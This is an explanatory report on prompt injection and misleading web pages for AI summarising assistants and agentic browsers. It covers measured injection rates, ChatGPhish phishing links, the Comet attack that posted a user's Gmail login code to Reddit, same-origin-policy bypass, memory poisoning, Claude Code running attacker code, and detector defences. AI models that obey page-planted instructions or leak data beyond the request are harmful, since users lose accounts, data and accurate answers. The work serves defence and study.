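| Instruction | False claims adopted, all documents | Well-known papers | Novels | New papers | True claims reported when summaries were correct |
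|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 25.8% | 33.0% | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 29.3% | 21.8% | 11.4% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 35.2% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 58.3% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 38.0% | 26.4% | 32.1% | 55.4% | 66.4% |

The researchers recommend "Verify" because it reduced the adoption of false claims without making the models reject true ones. But the reduction in this test was small and came mostly from two models, and adoption rose in three of the other four. "Compare" reduced the adoption of false claims more, but it also made the models drop some true ones.

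Neither instruction made much difference for the new papers, and "Verify" made none. This is to be expected, because a model that has never seen a document has no knowledge that contradicts the false claim. Telling the main model to be sceptical is therefore a weak safeguard for an assistant that reads unfamiliar web pages.

The test may understate how much follow-up requests help. The subagent returned the same stored summary every time, so a second request could never reveal the error. A real reader model rereads the page and may answer correctly the second time, especially if the new question asks for a quotation.

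The study also can't show how often ordinary reader models make mistakes, since the researchers planted every error. The planted claims were plausible and concerned a main point, while ordinary errors are often smaller, such as a forecast credited to the wrong person. A main model may catch ordinary errors at a different rate. The researchers tested some stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, only in a search test, where those models adopted about half of the false answers.

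A better safeguard is to give the main model evidence along with the answer. The reader model could return a quotation for each claim, and the software could check that the quotation appears on the page and copy the sentences on either side of it. The main model's input would then have included the asterisk next to "$12". This uses perhaps a hundred extra tokens per claim. It also passes text from the page to the model that can use tools, which is a security risk if the page is hostile.

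### When to open the page

Whether to open the page depends mainly on how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example of a team of eight, missing the second-year increase makes a two-year estimate $288 too low. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that error gives an expected loss of $14.40, and a PageGuide participant needed little more than a minute to check an answer. A minute's check is worthwhile before signing up for two years at a quoted price, but not for a museum's opening year looked up out of curiosity. For medical doses, legal deadlines and large payments, the user should open the page even if every quotation has passed.

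Some questions depend on the page's wording. If a user wants to know exactly when they can cancel, a paraphrase is not enough, and a quotation may stop just before the words that matter. The same applies to anything the user plans to quote to others.

An answer that something isn't on the page also needs a manual check, because there is no quotation to search for. Searching the page for several likely words is usually enough. For a price increase, these might be "renewal", "after" and "first year", along with an asterisk.

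A summary of a disputed matter can support every sentence with an accurate quotation and still omit the opposing case or make a partisan article seem neutral. The user needs to see who wrote the page and how they argue. Even opening the page may not be enough, since the other side's evidence could be elsewhere.

An unfamiliar site is worth opening even for a simple question, because the page may show warning signs that the answer leaves out. No check against the fetched text can catch a dishonest shop's false claims, because those claims are in the text. Users who are about to enter card details should also look up the company somewhere other than its own site.

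## How common hostile pages are and how they falsify answers

A hostile page can harm the user even if the assistant can only answer questions and can't send an email or make a payment. If the page makes the assistant say that a backup service keeps deleted files for a year when the service keeps them for a week, the user may lose the files. Restricting the assistant's other tools would not prevent that.

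### What a hostile page can change

Text on the backup service's page could make the model report a false price. It could also make the model leave out a warning, such as the footnote about the second year or a customer's complaint about lost files, and that omission would be even harder to notice. The model might respond to a neutral question about the plan by recommending that the user buy it. Its answer might also include a link or an image that the attacker chose, displayed in the assistant's own window.

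All of this is worse when the user can't see the page, because they can't tell that the summary doesn't match the reviews. A separate reader model keeps the page's text away from the main model's tools, but it doesn't solve this problem because the main model will usually pass on a false report from the reader. Yang and colleagues found this when they deliberately altered such reports.

### A test with about 280 web pages

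In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested how easily hidden text changes a model's summary of a web page. They built about 280 simple pages, including blog posts, product listings and collections of reviews. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with an added instruction, hidden from visitors by one of eight methods chosen at random. Two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, received each page's full HTML and visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary. The researchers read the summaries and counted an injection as successful if the summary showed the intended effect.

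Llama followed the hidden instruction on 41 of the 140 altered pages (29%) and Gemma on 22 (16%). There are several reasons not to apply these rates to a current assistant, including the age of the models (Gemma dates from 2024 and Llama from 2025).

An attack could count as successful without producing a believable falsehood. In the paper's main example, a hidden instruction made a model summarise a page of reviews in pirate slang, which readers would easily notice. Models may also follow instructions to change their style more readily than instructions to state falsehoods. The success rate for convincing false statements was therefore probably lower than the overall rate, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for style and facts.

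The pages were also artificial. In its normal summary, the model described the same reviews as nonsensical phrases full of business jargon. If the other pages contained similar filler, the hidden instruction may have been the clearest sentence on the page.

The models also received code that many assistants remove before the model reads the page. In 31 of the 41 successful attacks on Llama and 13 of the 22 on Gemma, the instructions were in metadata, comments or scripts, which extraction usually discards. Without these, the success rates fall to about 7% and 6%. This correction is rough, because some hidden text that failed inside the HTML might have worked once extraction had removed the surrounding code.

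The researchers also used software to score how similar in meaning the summaries of the clean and altered versions of each page were. The average scores were almost the same for the two models (0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, where 1 is identical), although Llama had followed nearly twice as many instructions. A developer therefore can't rely on a similarity score to tell whether an injection worked and has to read the summaries.

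### Links and images in ChatGPT's summaries

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026, showed that text on a web page could put working links and images into ChatGPT's summary of it. The researchers opened a page in Firefox and chose the option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a false security alert about the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had picked. The alert looked like the rest of the answer, and nothing indicated that it came from the page.

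An image can do harm even if the user never clicks anything. ChatGPT's website loaded the image automatically from the researchers' server, which recorded the user's network address, browser type and the time. If the image is a QR code, a user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the computer's blocklists and password manager can't give a warning.

The attack worked on a project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub and on an ordinary web page the researchers had made. Permiso blames the way ChatGPT displays its answers, not Firefox, and expects the same problem in any browser-based summariser that displays links and images from untrusted pages without marking their source. The attack exploits the trust people place in ChatGPT's window. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that it doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

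Permiso sells security products, so it benefits from alarming findings, and it reports neither a success rate nor any victims. However, CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published its findings.

According to Permiso's timeline, OpenAI couldn't reproduce the problem from the first report, sent on April 29, because the report lacked detail. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme classed a fuller report on May 1 as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier one, which would mean OpenAI already knew about the problem. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a fix. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early June OpenAI had added Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing and some other features to prevent data theft. Turning off browsing may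 not help here, because in Permiso's tests Firefox supplied the page.

### How common such text is

These tests don't measure how often a user will come across a hostile page. The best source on that is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). The public archive Common Crawl had saved the pages in October 2025.

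The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

About eight pages in every million are hostile. Someone who asked about 50 random pages a day would meet one roughly every seven years, while a service that read ten million a day would meet about 80 daily. But people don't choose pages at random, and the rate varied between sites. It was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher on sites ranked below 100,000. Shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates even in some of the more popular groups.

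The true figure is higher, because the search could only find explicit text that used known phrases. It missed most injections written in other languages, in disguised wording or inside images. Common Crawl also doesn't include pages behind a login or versions that a site sends only to AI visitors.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators themselves were responsible for 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that other organisations had placed on the site, such as job adverts. Only 2% were in comments and other user posts, but these were spread over 81 of the 285 hosts (28%), so the 2% figure understates how many of the affected sites had injections posted by users.

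Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that earlier copy.

### What the text is for

Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that scan the internet for connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They sorted the injections by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several purposes.

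| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keeping AI systems from using content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% |
| Exposing AI bots, for example among job applicants | 3,096 | 20% |
| Changing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, person or site | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

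Most of these injections don't try to deceive anyone who reads the answer. If a summary turns into random numbers, the user can see that something went wrong. Many of the injections were written by site owners who object to AI companies collecting their text. These owners probably weren't thinking of people who only want to know what one page says, but the injections can still make those people's answers worse.

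The promotional tenth is more worrying for a page-reading assistant, because a flattering summary looks normal. It included 1,040 injections that promoted content or products and 502 that demanded positive reviews. But these injections were on only 1,257 pages, 540 of them on a single host. Even if all of those pages had come from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one in a million of its pages.

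Google's 2026 report on its own search of Common Crawl had separate categories for jokes and for harmless advice to AI readers, which Khodayari and colleagues did not. Common Crawl's monthly archives each hold two to three billion pages. Google also searched for typical phrases, then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each passage and had people check the results. It found many pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners helpfully asked AI summaries to include relevant background. Others promoted their businesses or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

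Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, along with commands to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. Most of the people behind them seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. The report gives no totals or shares for these categories, but it says that the malicious ones grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But the figure compares only two dates, and if the numbers were small, a few new sites could account for the whole increase.

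Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a third measurement, *Fooling AI Agents*, in March 2026, based on the company's own monitoring data. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6% of cases, but 14.2% tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past AI systems that moderate content. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only about 1% of the injections contained destructive commands.

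Much of this difference probably comes from where the pages were found, since a security company's monitoring presumably picks up more malicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 also doesn't give its sample size, so 14.2% could mean a handful of pages or thousands, and its parent company sells protection against these attacks. Unit 42's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the web as a whole.

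Unit 42 described a site impersonating a popular betting company, with footer text that promoted it to AI systems as the one to trust. A spa's website contained text meant to make models write only praise and claim that the spa was better than its competitors. A scam advert for sunglasses contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that approve adverts, though Unit 42 knew of no case in which this had worked on a real ad-approval system.

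Unit 42's report also begins with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. Text addressed to a model isn't necessarily hostile, and a tool that blocked every page with such a request would block some of the best material on staying safe.

### How often real injections work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found changed models' summaries. They picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, each in four formats. They read all 5,200 results.

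| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, and assistants often use it because it is short. Extracting the text from HTML removes the signs that a passage is hidden. However, the table makes HTML look safer than it is, because many pages were too long for the models in that format and caused errors, so the models couldn't follow the injections.

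On plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Developers often choose a small model as the reader, but the small models in this test had at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a commercial reader model may well do better. GPT-5.4 and a ByteDance model, the only closed models tested, followed five injections in 800 attempts across all formats.

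In six cases, a model pointed out that the injected text was suspicious but still followed its instructions, for example by switching to German.

The figure for plain text could be too low. About half of the injections in the full collection were in response headers, which a server sends with a page but which aren't part of its text. If some of the 100 came from headers or comments, the plain-text versions may not have contained them. The test also counted each distinct injection once, however many pages used it.

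If eight pages in a million contain an injection and 3.9% of injections work, then very roughly one page in three million would contain one that changes a summary. Most of those changes would be obvious nonsense. When a user picks a page for ordinary reasons, the model is far more likely to make a mistake without any injection. In the browser study by Xia and colleagues, about one sentence in seven misreported the article.

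The estimate doesn't apply to a page written to target a particular AI system. Most of the injections in the collection were fixed, clumsy texts aimed at any AI system that read the page. A seller who knows that customers will ask a particular assistant about a product can test different wordings on it until one works.

### Instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some companies influence assistants through a "Summarize with AI" button on their sites rather than through the page's text. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include an instruction to store a favourable statement about the company in the assistant's memory, the notes that many assistants keep about a user from one conversation to the next.

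Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes it easy to add such a button to a site, and its makers advertise it as a way to get more citations from AI.

Here the instruction arrives as part of the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's words from a page's text would follow it. The effect can also last longer than that of an ordinary injection, which usually affects only the conversation in which the model reads the page. A stored memory could influence a product recommendation weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

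Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked these buttons or how many assistants stored the statements. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. The links came from email, so the count of 31 companies doesn't show how many websites have such buttons. Users can check a button's address before clicking, and most assistants let them view and delete stored memories.

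### Injection and ordinary falsehood

A page can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Suppose the backup service's page falsely states that the service keeps deleted files for a year. The model reports the claim accurately and gets full marks for faithfulness. Software that looks for injections does not flag the claim, and a model that is better at resisting injections is just as likely to repeat it.

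An injection works because the model treats part of the page as an instruction, whereas the model correctly treats a false claim as information. Imagining a person reading the same sentence helps to tell them apart. Most people would ignore an order to praise a spa, but they could easily believe that the spa had won an award.

The owner of a page can lie without using an injection, but doesn't control everything on the page. An injected instruction can make the model ignore bad reviews, which a false claim next to them can't reliably do. Someone who can post only a comment could also use an instruction to try to change the summary of the whole page, whereas a false comment would normally be just one opinion among many.

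Hiding the text helps with both methods, because the owner can show people an honest page and give the model a different one. In December 2024, the Guardian's *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT's search feature on pages with hidden content, which could be an instruction or a large amount of praise for a product. These techniques could produce a positive assessment even when the page also contained negative reviews. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but hidden praise is still a problem in principle, because it contains no instruction for a model to refuse.

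Time magazine's advertisements for AI systems are a milder version of this, because they carry a label.

Ordinary falsehoods surely appear on far more than eight pages in a million, since people were writing false advertising and fake reviews long before they wrote for language models. Even a complete solution to prompt injection would not remove these falsehoods.

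## How a hostile page can reach private data and accounts

A user who asks for a summary of a page has given permission only to read that page. If the assistant can only read and reply, a hostile page can falsify the reply or put a deceptive link in it. But an assistant built into a browser may also be able to open the user's email, and a coding assistant can run commands. These abilities stay on even when the user asks for something simple.

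### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. In Willison's example, a user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to email the user's private data to a stranger. Even if the model obeys, the theft fails if it can't access the data or has no way to send it out.

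| What the assistant has besides the page | What a hostile page can gain |
|---|---|
| Only the user's question | A false answer |
| Private data, but no way to send it | A false answer, perhaps with private details that only the user sees |
| A way to send or post, but no private data | Messages or posts in the user's name |
| Private data and a way to send it | The data itself |

A page-reading assistant nearly always holds some private data, because its conversation with the user is itself private data. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents. When the researchers asked it to summarise a page, it copied the conversation history into a form on a site they controlled and submitted it. Mozilla confirmed a fix on June 1, 2026, less than three weeks after the report,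 and Brave checked that it worked.

Fetching a page can itself leak private data. A web address can contain almost any text, so requesting an address that ends in the user's name sends that name to whoever runs the server. Anthropic therefore limited the fetch tool in its ordinary Claude chat to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned.

Willison (2026) described a gap in that rule in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul built a site that used this to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, which were in Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following such links. This makes the tool a little less useful, because if the backup service's pricing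 page links to the full terms, the user may have to paste in the second address.

Vendors usually fix these vulnerabilities by blocking the route through which data could be sent to the attacker. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, but most of the fixes did not make the model better at resisting malicious instructions.

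Checking for the combination only shows whether private data could be stolen. An assistant that can buy things or delete files could do serious damage without any private data leaving the user's computer.

### The Reddit comment and the Gmail account

The best-known case of a summary request gone wrong involves Perplexity's browser, Comet. Chaikin and Sahib published it in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was then developing a similar feature for its own assistant, Leo.

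In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked the button for summarising the page in Perplexity's Comet browser. One of the comments contained instructions behind a spoiler cover, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The assistant followed the instructions without any further action from the user. It went to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail, collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both in a public reply on Reddit. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account.

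The private data came from Gmail, the untrusted text came from the comment, and the data left through the reply box. The attacker didn't need to break into Gmail, because the user was already logged in. The attacker didn't need a website either, because anyone who can comment on Reddit can add text to a page that thousands of people might ask an assistant to summarise.

Brave reported the vulnerability on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. By August 13 the vulnerability seemed fixed, and Brave published an article about it a week later. Brave later found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, added a note to the article and reported the problem again.

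Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a fix can stop the reported attack and still miss a variation. In October 2025, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to attack Comet, through text in the image of a page. This attack worked as soon as the user asked the assistant to visit the page, even if they didn't ask for a summary.

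Trail of Bits, which Perplexity hired to test the security of its Comet browser before launch, found much the same thing as Brave, which had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's faults. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

The same problem applies to Brave's own plans. Its first suggestion was for the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's content before sending both to the model. In a post also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) replied that nobody had found a convincing way to make a model treat the two differently. He expected that an assistant with these powers over a browser could not be made safe.

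### The browser rule that an assistant can undo

Browsers have had a same-origin policy since 1995. It stops scripts, the small programs that a page sends to the browser, from reading data that belongs to a different site, so a person can open a dubious website in one tab while logged in to a bank in another.

The browser decides what counts as the same site by comparing three parts of the address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the rule as

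origin = (scheme, hostname, port)

where the scheme is usually http or https and the port is a number that is normally left out of the address. For the backup service's pricing page, the origin might be (https, example.com, 443). A script on the service's terms page has the same origin and can read the pricing page. A script on bank.com can't, and neither can one on www.example.com, because even that small difference in the hostname makes it a different origin.

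The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because the browser treats this as intentional. An assistant acts with the user's access, so it can read the bank's page while the user is logged in and type into other pages. If text on a hostile page can steer the assistant, an attacker can use it to do what the browser would have blocked a script from doing.

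To resist prompt injection, the assistant then relies on a model's judgement, which sometimes fails, so the user loses the protection of a mechanical rule that works every time.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers for this weakness in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They used their own test sites and asked each browser's assistant what it could see and do. Many web pages contain a frame that displays part of another site, such as an advert or a video, and the researchers checked whether the assistant could read inside it.

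| Assistant | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in a mode named Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
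| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four can read another site's data and type it elsewhere, so a successful injection could get around the same-origin policy. Two of them, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

The researchers carried out a working theft only on Atlas, where the outer page stole text from the frame inside it and the frame stole text from the page around it. Theft by the frame is more serious, because sites with valuable data often refuse to appear inside other sites' pages, but many pages with private information carry adverts from other sites.

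On the other three browsers, the researchers found the conditions for a theft but no injection that worked. They hadn't tried very hard, because they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds. In their basic test, the user asked the assistant to follow the page's instructions. Atlas complied, and the other three refused. The Atlas result is weaker evidence than the Comet case, because the Comet user had asked only for a summary.

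OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The evidence did have that gap, but OpenAI's reason doesn't address the point about design. The University of Washington later said that Perplexity also declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, and the researchers had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the work. Microsoft's Edge was among the more restricted browsers, although it was also the only one to read tabs from other sites without asking.

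The paper recommends that people avoid such browsers for now. The researchers' online summary only advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own scripts on any page.

Firefox was the least risky browser in the study and also the least capable. Its assistant received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and it couldn't act on any site. Someone who only wants a summary loses very little with this design. The other browsers' extra powers are useful for tasks such as booking a flight, but they add risk even for users who never ask for that kind of help.

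### How often a determined attacker succeeds

Wang and colleagues used carefully written injections and counted how often they worked, neither of which the Washington study did. In each run, the user first had the assistant do a task on a page with private information, such as an inbox or a bank account. The user then went to a second site and asked for something ordinary, such as a reply to a comment. The second page contained an injected request for details from the first. The assistant could supply them because its context window still held what it had read on the first site.

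The researchers counted a leak only if the assistant wrote exactly the requested data into the second page. They paired each of ten kinds of private page with each of five kinds of public page and ran every pairing three times, for a total of 150 trials per combination of commercial browser and model. Atlas leaked the data in 99 trials (66%), and Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 92 (61%). Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 trials on public pages that imitated Google Forms but in only 12 of 30 on imitations of GitHub, perhaps because people normally enter personal details in forms.

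These rates describe what a skilled attacker can achieve under favourable conditions. A model had generated the pages, and the researchers fitted the injected text to each one. The user had also asked the assistant to write something on the second site, so it already had a reason to type there. If the user had asked only for a summary, an attacker would first have had to make the assistant start writing. Still, the better-written text worked on Comet in most trials, although Comet had refused the simple attempt in the Washington study a few months earlier.

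Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. The researchers put one site in a frame on another and asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an assistant, to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box on the outer site. BrowserOS copied the framed site's data into the box every time. Although the request covered the whole page, few users know which parts of a page belong to someone else. When the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained an injection, the researchers saw no leaks.

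### Memory that mixes sites

An assistant can keep information from a page after the user closes the tab. Three of the browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested (Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, and Comet) could use information from earlier conversations when the user was on a different site. The test pages each listed different animals that a fictional person named Alice liked. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it named seven, drawn from "past conversations and pages you visited".

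The list was correct, but a hostile site could have added an eighth animal. The researchers give the example of a fake banking site with a false phone number. The assistant might identify the site as a fraud during the visit and still store the number. If the user later asks for the bank's number, the assistant may give the false one because it no longer has a record of the source. The attack works without prompt injection, because the assistant only has to store a false fact.

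An instruction could survive in the same way. Roesner told the University of Washington that some assistants mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing their memory. An assistant may reject an instruction while reading the page it came from, then follow it later if the assistant's notes include the instruction but not its source.

The Washington researchers saw assistants mix information from different sites, but they didn't test a poisoned memory on any of the browsers. In another study from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, researchers planted hostile text in the memory files of AI agents. The text could affect later sessions as well as the current one, and the results depended on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

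Contaminated memory is harder to trace than an ordinary injection. A user who gets a strange summary can suspect the page it describes, but a user who gets a wrong phone number three weeks later won't know which page to suspect.

### When Claude Code ran a stranger's program

A coding assistant can do more damage than a browser because it can run programs on the user's computer. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports a demonstration that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2026. When asked to summarise a website, Claude Code ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts.

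Claude Code's WebFetch normally gives the page to a separate reader model, which partly protects the main model. Rehberger's site made that fetch fail, and the main model then downloaded the page with a command and read the raw content itself, without being told to. Any hostile site owner can bypass the reader by refusing WebFetch's requests, so a design with a reader model is only as safe as what the assistant does when the fetch fails.

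Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, with three, three and four successes. Rehberger warned that the samples were small, and three successes in five tries are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The attack clearly works, but the 80% rate of the most successful version isn't a reliable estimate.

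The tests used Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe) approves the assistant's actions in place of the user. Auto Mode had been the default since mid-August. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. That may be true of each step, since Claude Code is supposed to download files and write programs, but it explains the whole sequence less well, because the user had asked for a summary.

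An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had found no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 in Auto Mode, in 72 scenarios run ten times each. This result and Rehberger's can both be right. A reader pointed out to Willison, who agreed, that Rehberger's attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed an instruction from the website. Instead, the site set up conditions in which a reasonable action by the model had a harmful effect. A model that ignored every instruction in a page could still fall for this attack.

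### From demonstrations to real victims

Researchers staged every attack described here, so the results can't show how often people lose data this way. The limited evidence suggests that it is rare so far. Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any attempts at data theft among the injections they collected, although their search could easily have missed text written for one particular assistant.

The demonstrations also go out of date. Mozilla and Anthropic have fixed the vulnerabilities in Tabstack and Claude's chat, Perplexity has changed Comet since Brave's first report, and OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to end in August 2026. Neither a published attack nor a published fix is good evidence of whether the current version of a product is safe. In Comet's case, a new test got past the first fix one day later.

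A low rate of successful attacks is less reassuring for theft than for false answers. A wrong price costs the user the difference from the real price, but an attacker who gets into an email account can usually reset the passwords of the accounts registered to that address.

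## Defending the assistant against instructions in pages

A developer can defend an assistant before the model reads a page, while it reads, or afterwards. The first two kinds of defence are meant to stop an injection from working, and the third is meant to limit the damage from one that has worked. None gives complete protection, so most products combine several.

### Removing text that a person can't see

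A model rarely needs text that a visitor can't see, so the software can work out how a browser would display the page and drop any invisible text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants, five of them hidden from people. Ordinary extraction dropped two of the hidden instructions because one was in a code comment and the other in an image description. The three hidden by styling came through as normal text, along with the sixth, a visible note. A filter that applied the page's styling should have removed those three and left only the note.

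The main drawback is that opening a page in a full browser is much slower than downloading it. Designers also have to decide whether the filter should keep text that appears only after a click. The Reddit comment that hijacked Comet was behind a spoiler cover, and a filter strict enough to drop it would also drop the collapsed answers in an FAQ.

This defence does nothing about visible text, including every review and comment that strangers have posted.

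### Screening pages with a detector

A detector is a program, usually a language model, that checks a page for injections before the assistant acts on it. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues trained one for *BrowseSafe* (2025) and released it that November with the pages they had tested it on. Some of them work at Perplexity, which had good reason to want a detector because Brave had published its attack on Perplexity's Comet browser three months earlier.

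The researchers started from 100,000 anonymised page reads by a browser assistant with millions of users. Each test page combines text from a real website with newly generated HTML. They added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and code comments, so that a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every page with hidden text. They then added injections to about half the pages, covering 11 types of attack in styles ranging from blunt commands to text that reads like a routine customer-service notice. Some injections were in code that a browser doesn't display, and a language model worked others into the visible text.

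The full set has 14,719 pages, of which 11,039 were for training and 3,680 for testing. BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the hostile test pages, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. The researchers describe a setting that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, but their scores imply a slightly higher rate. They report a balanced accuracy of 0.912, which is the average of the share of hostile pages caught and the share of clean pages passed:

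0.912 = ½ × (0.841 + share of clean pages passed)

BrowseSafe therefore passed 98.3% of the clean pages and flagged 1.7%. The same calculation gives false-alarm rates for the other models in the test:

| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the most reasoning | 80.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, with medium reasoning | 79.2% | 5.8% |
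| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 86.6% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 66.4% | Under 1% |
| PromptGuard-2, 86 million parameters | 22.1% | Under 1% |

BrowseSafe took less than a second per page, GPT-5 took about two seconds, and Sonnet took 23 to 36 seconds. With the most reasoning, Sonnet also refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 pages, and the researchers counted those refusals as alarms.

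The comparison favours BrowseSafe, because only BrowseSafe had been trained on pages of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues accept that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. They also trained versions of BrowseSafe with some websites, types of attack or hiding places left out, and these are a fairer guide to its performance on the open web. The standard version had an F1 score, which combines catching hostile pages with avoiding false alarms, of 0.905 out of a maximum of 1. The other versions scored 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on unfamiliar hiding places.

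Detectors also tend to be weakest on the injections the assistant most needs them to catch. Averaged over more than 20 models, balanced accuracy was 84.9% for blunt commands and 74.6% for camouflaged ones, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors caught injections in visible text less easily than those in undisplayed code, which a hidden-text filter would already have removed.

For a page-reading assistant, the choice of attacks in the benchmark matters more than any of these scores. Nearly all of the injections are meant to steal data or do something similar. The results don't show how often BrowseSafe would detect an injection with a different aim, such as a review that instructs the model to leave out complaints.

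A developer who adds a detector should run it on the raw page rather than a summary, because the injection may have affected the summary or been left out of it. BrowseSafe runs alongside the assistant's own planning, so most of its running time adds no delay. If the detector flags a page, the software replaces the page with a notice explaining why it is unavailable. The notice leaves out the hostile text, since quoting it could trigger the attack.

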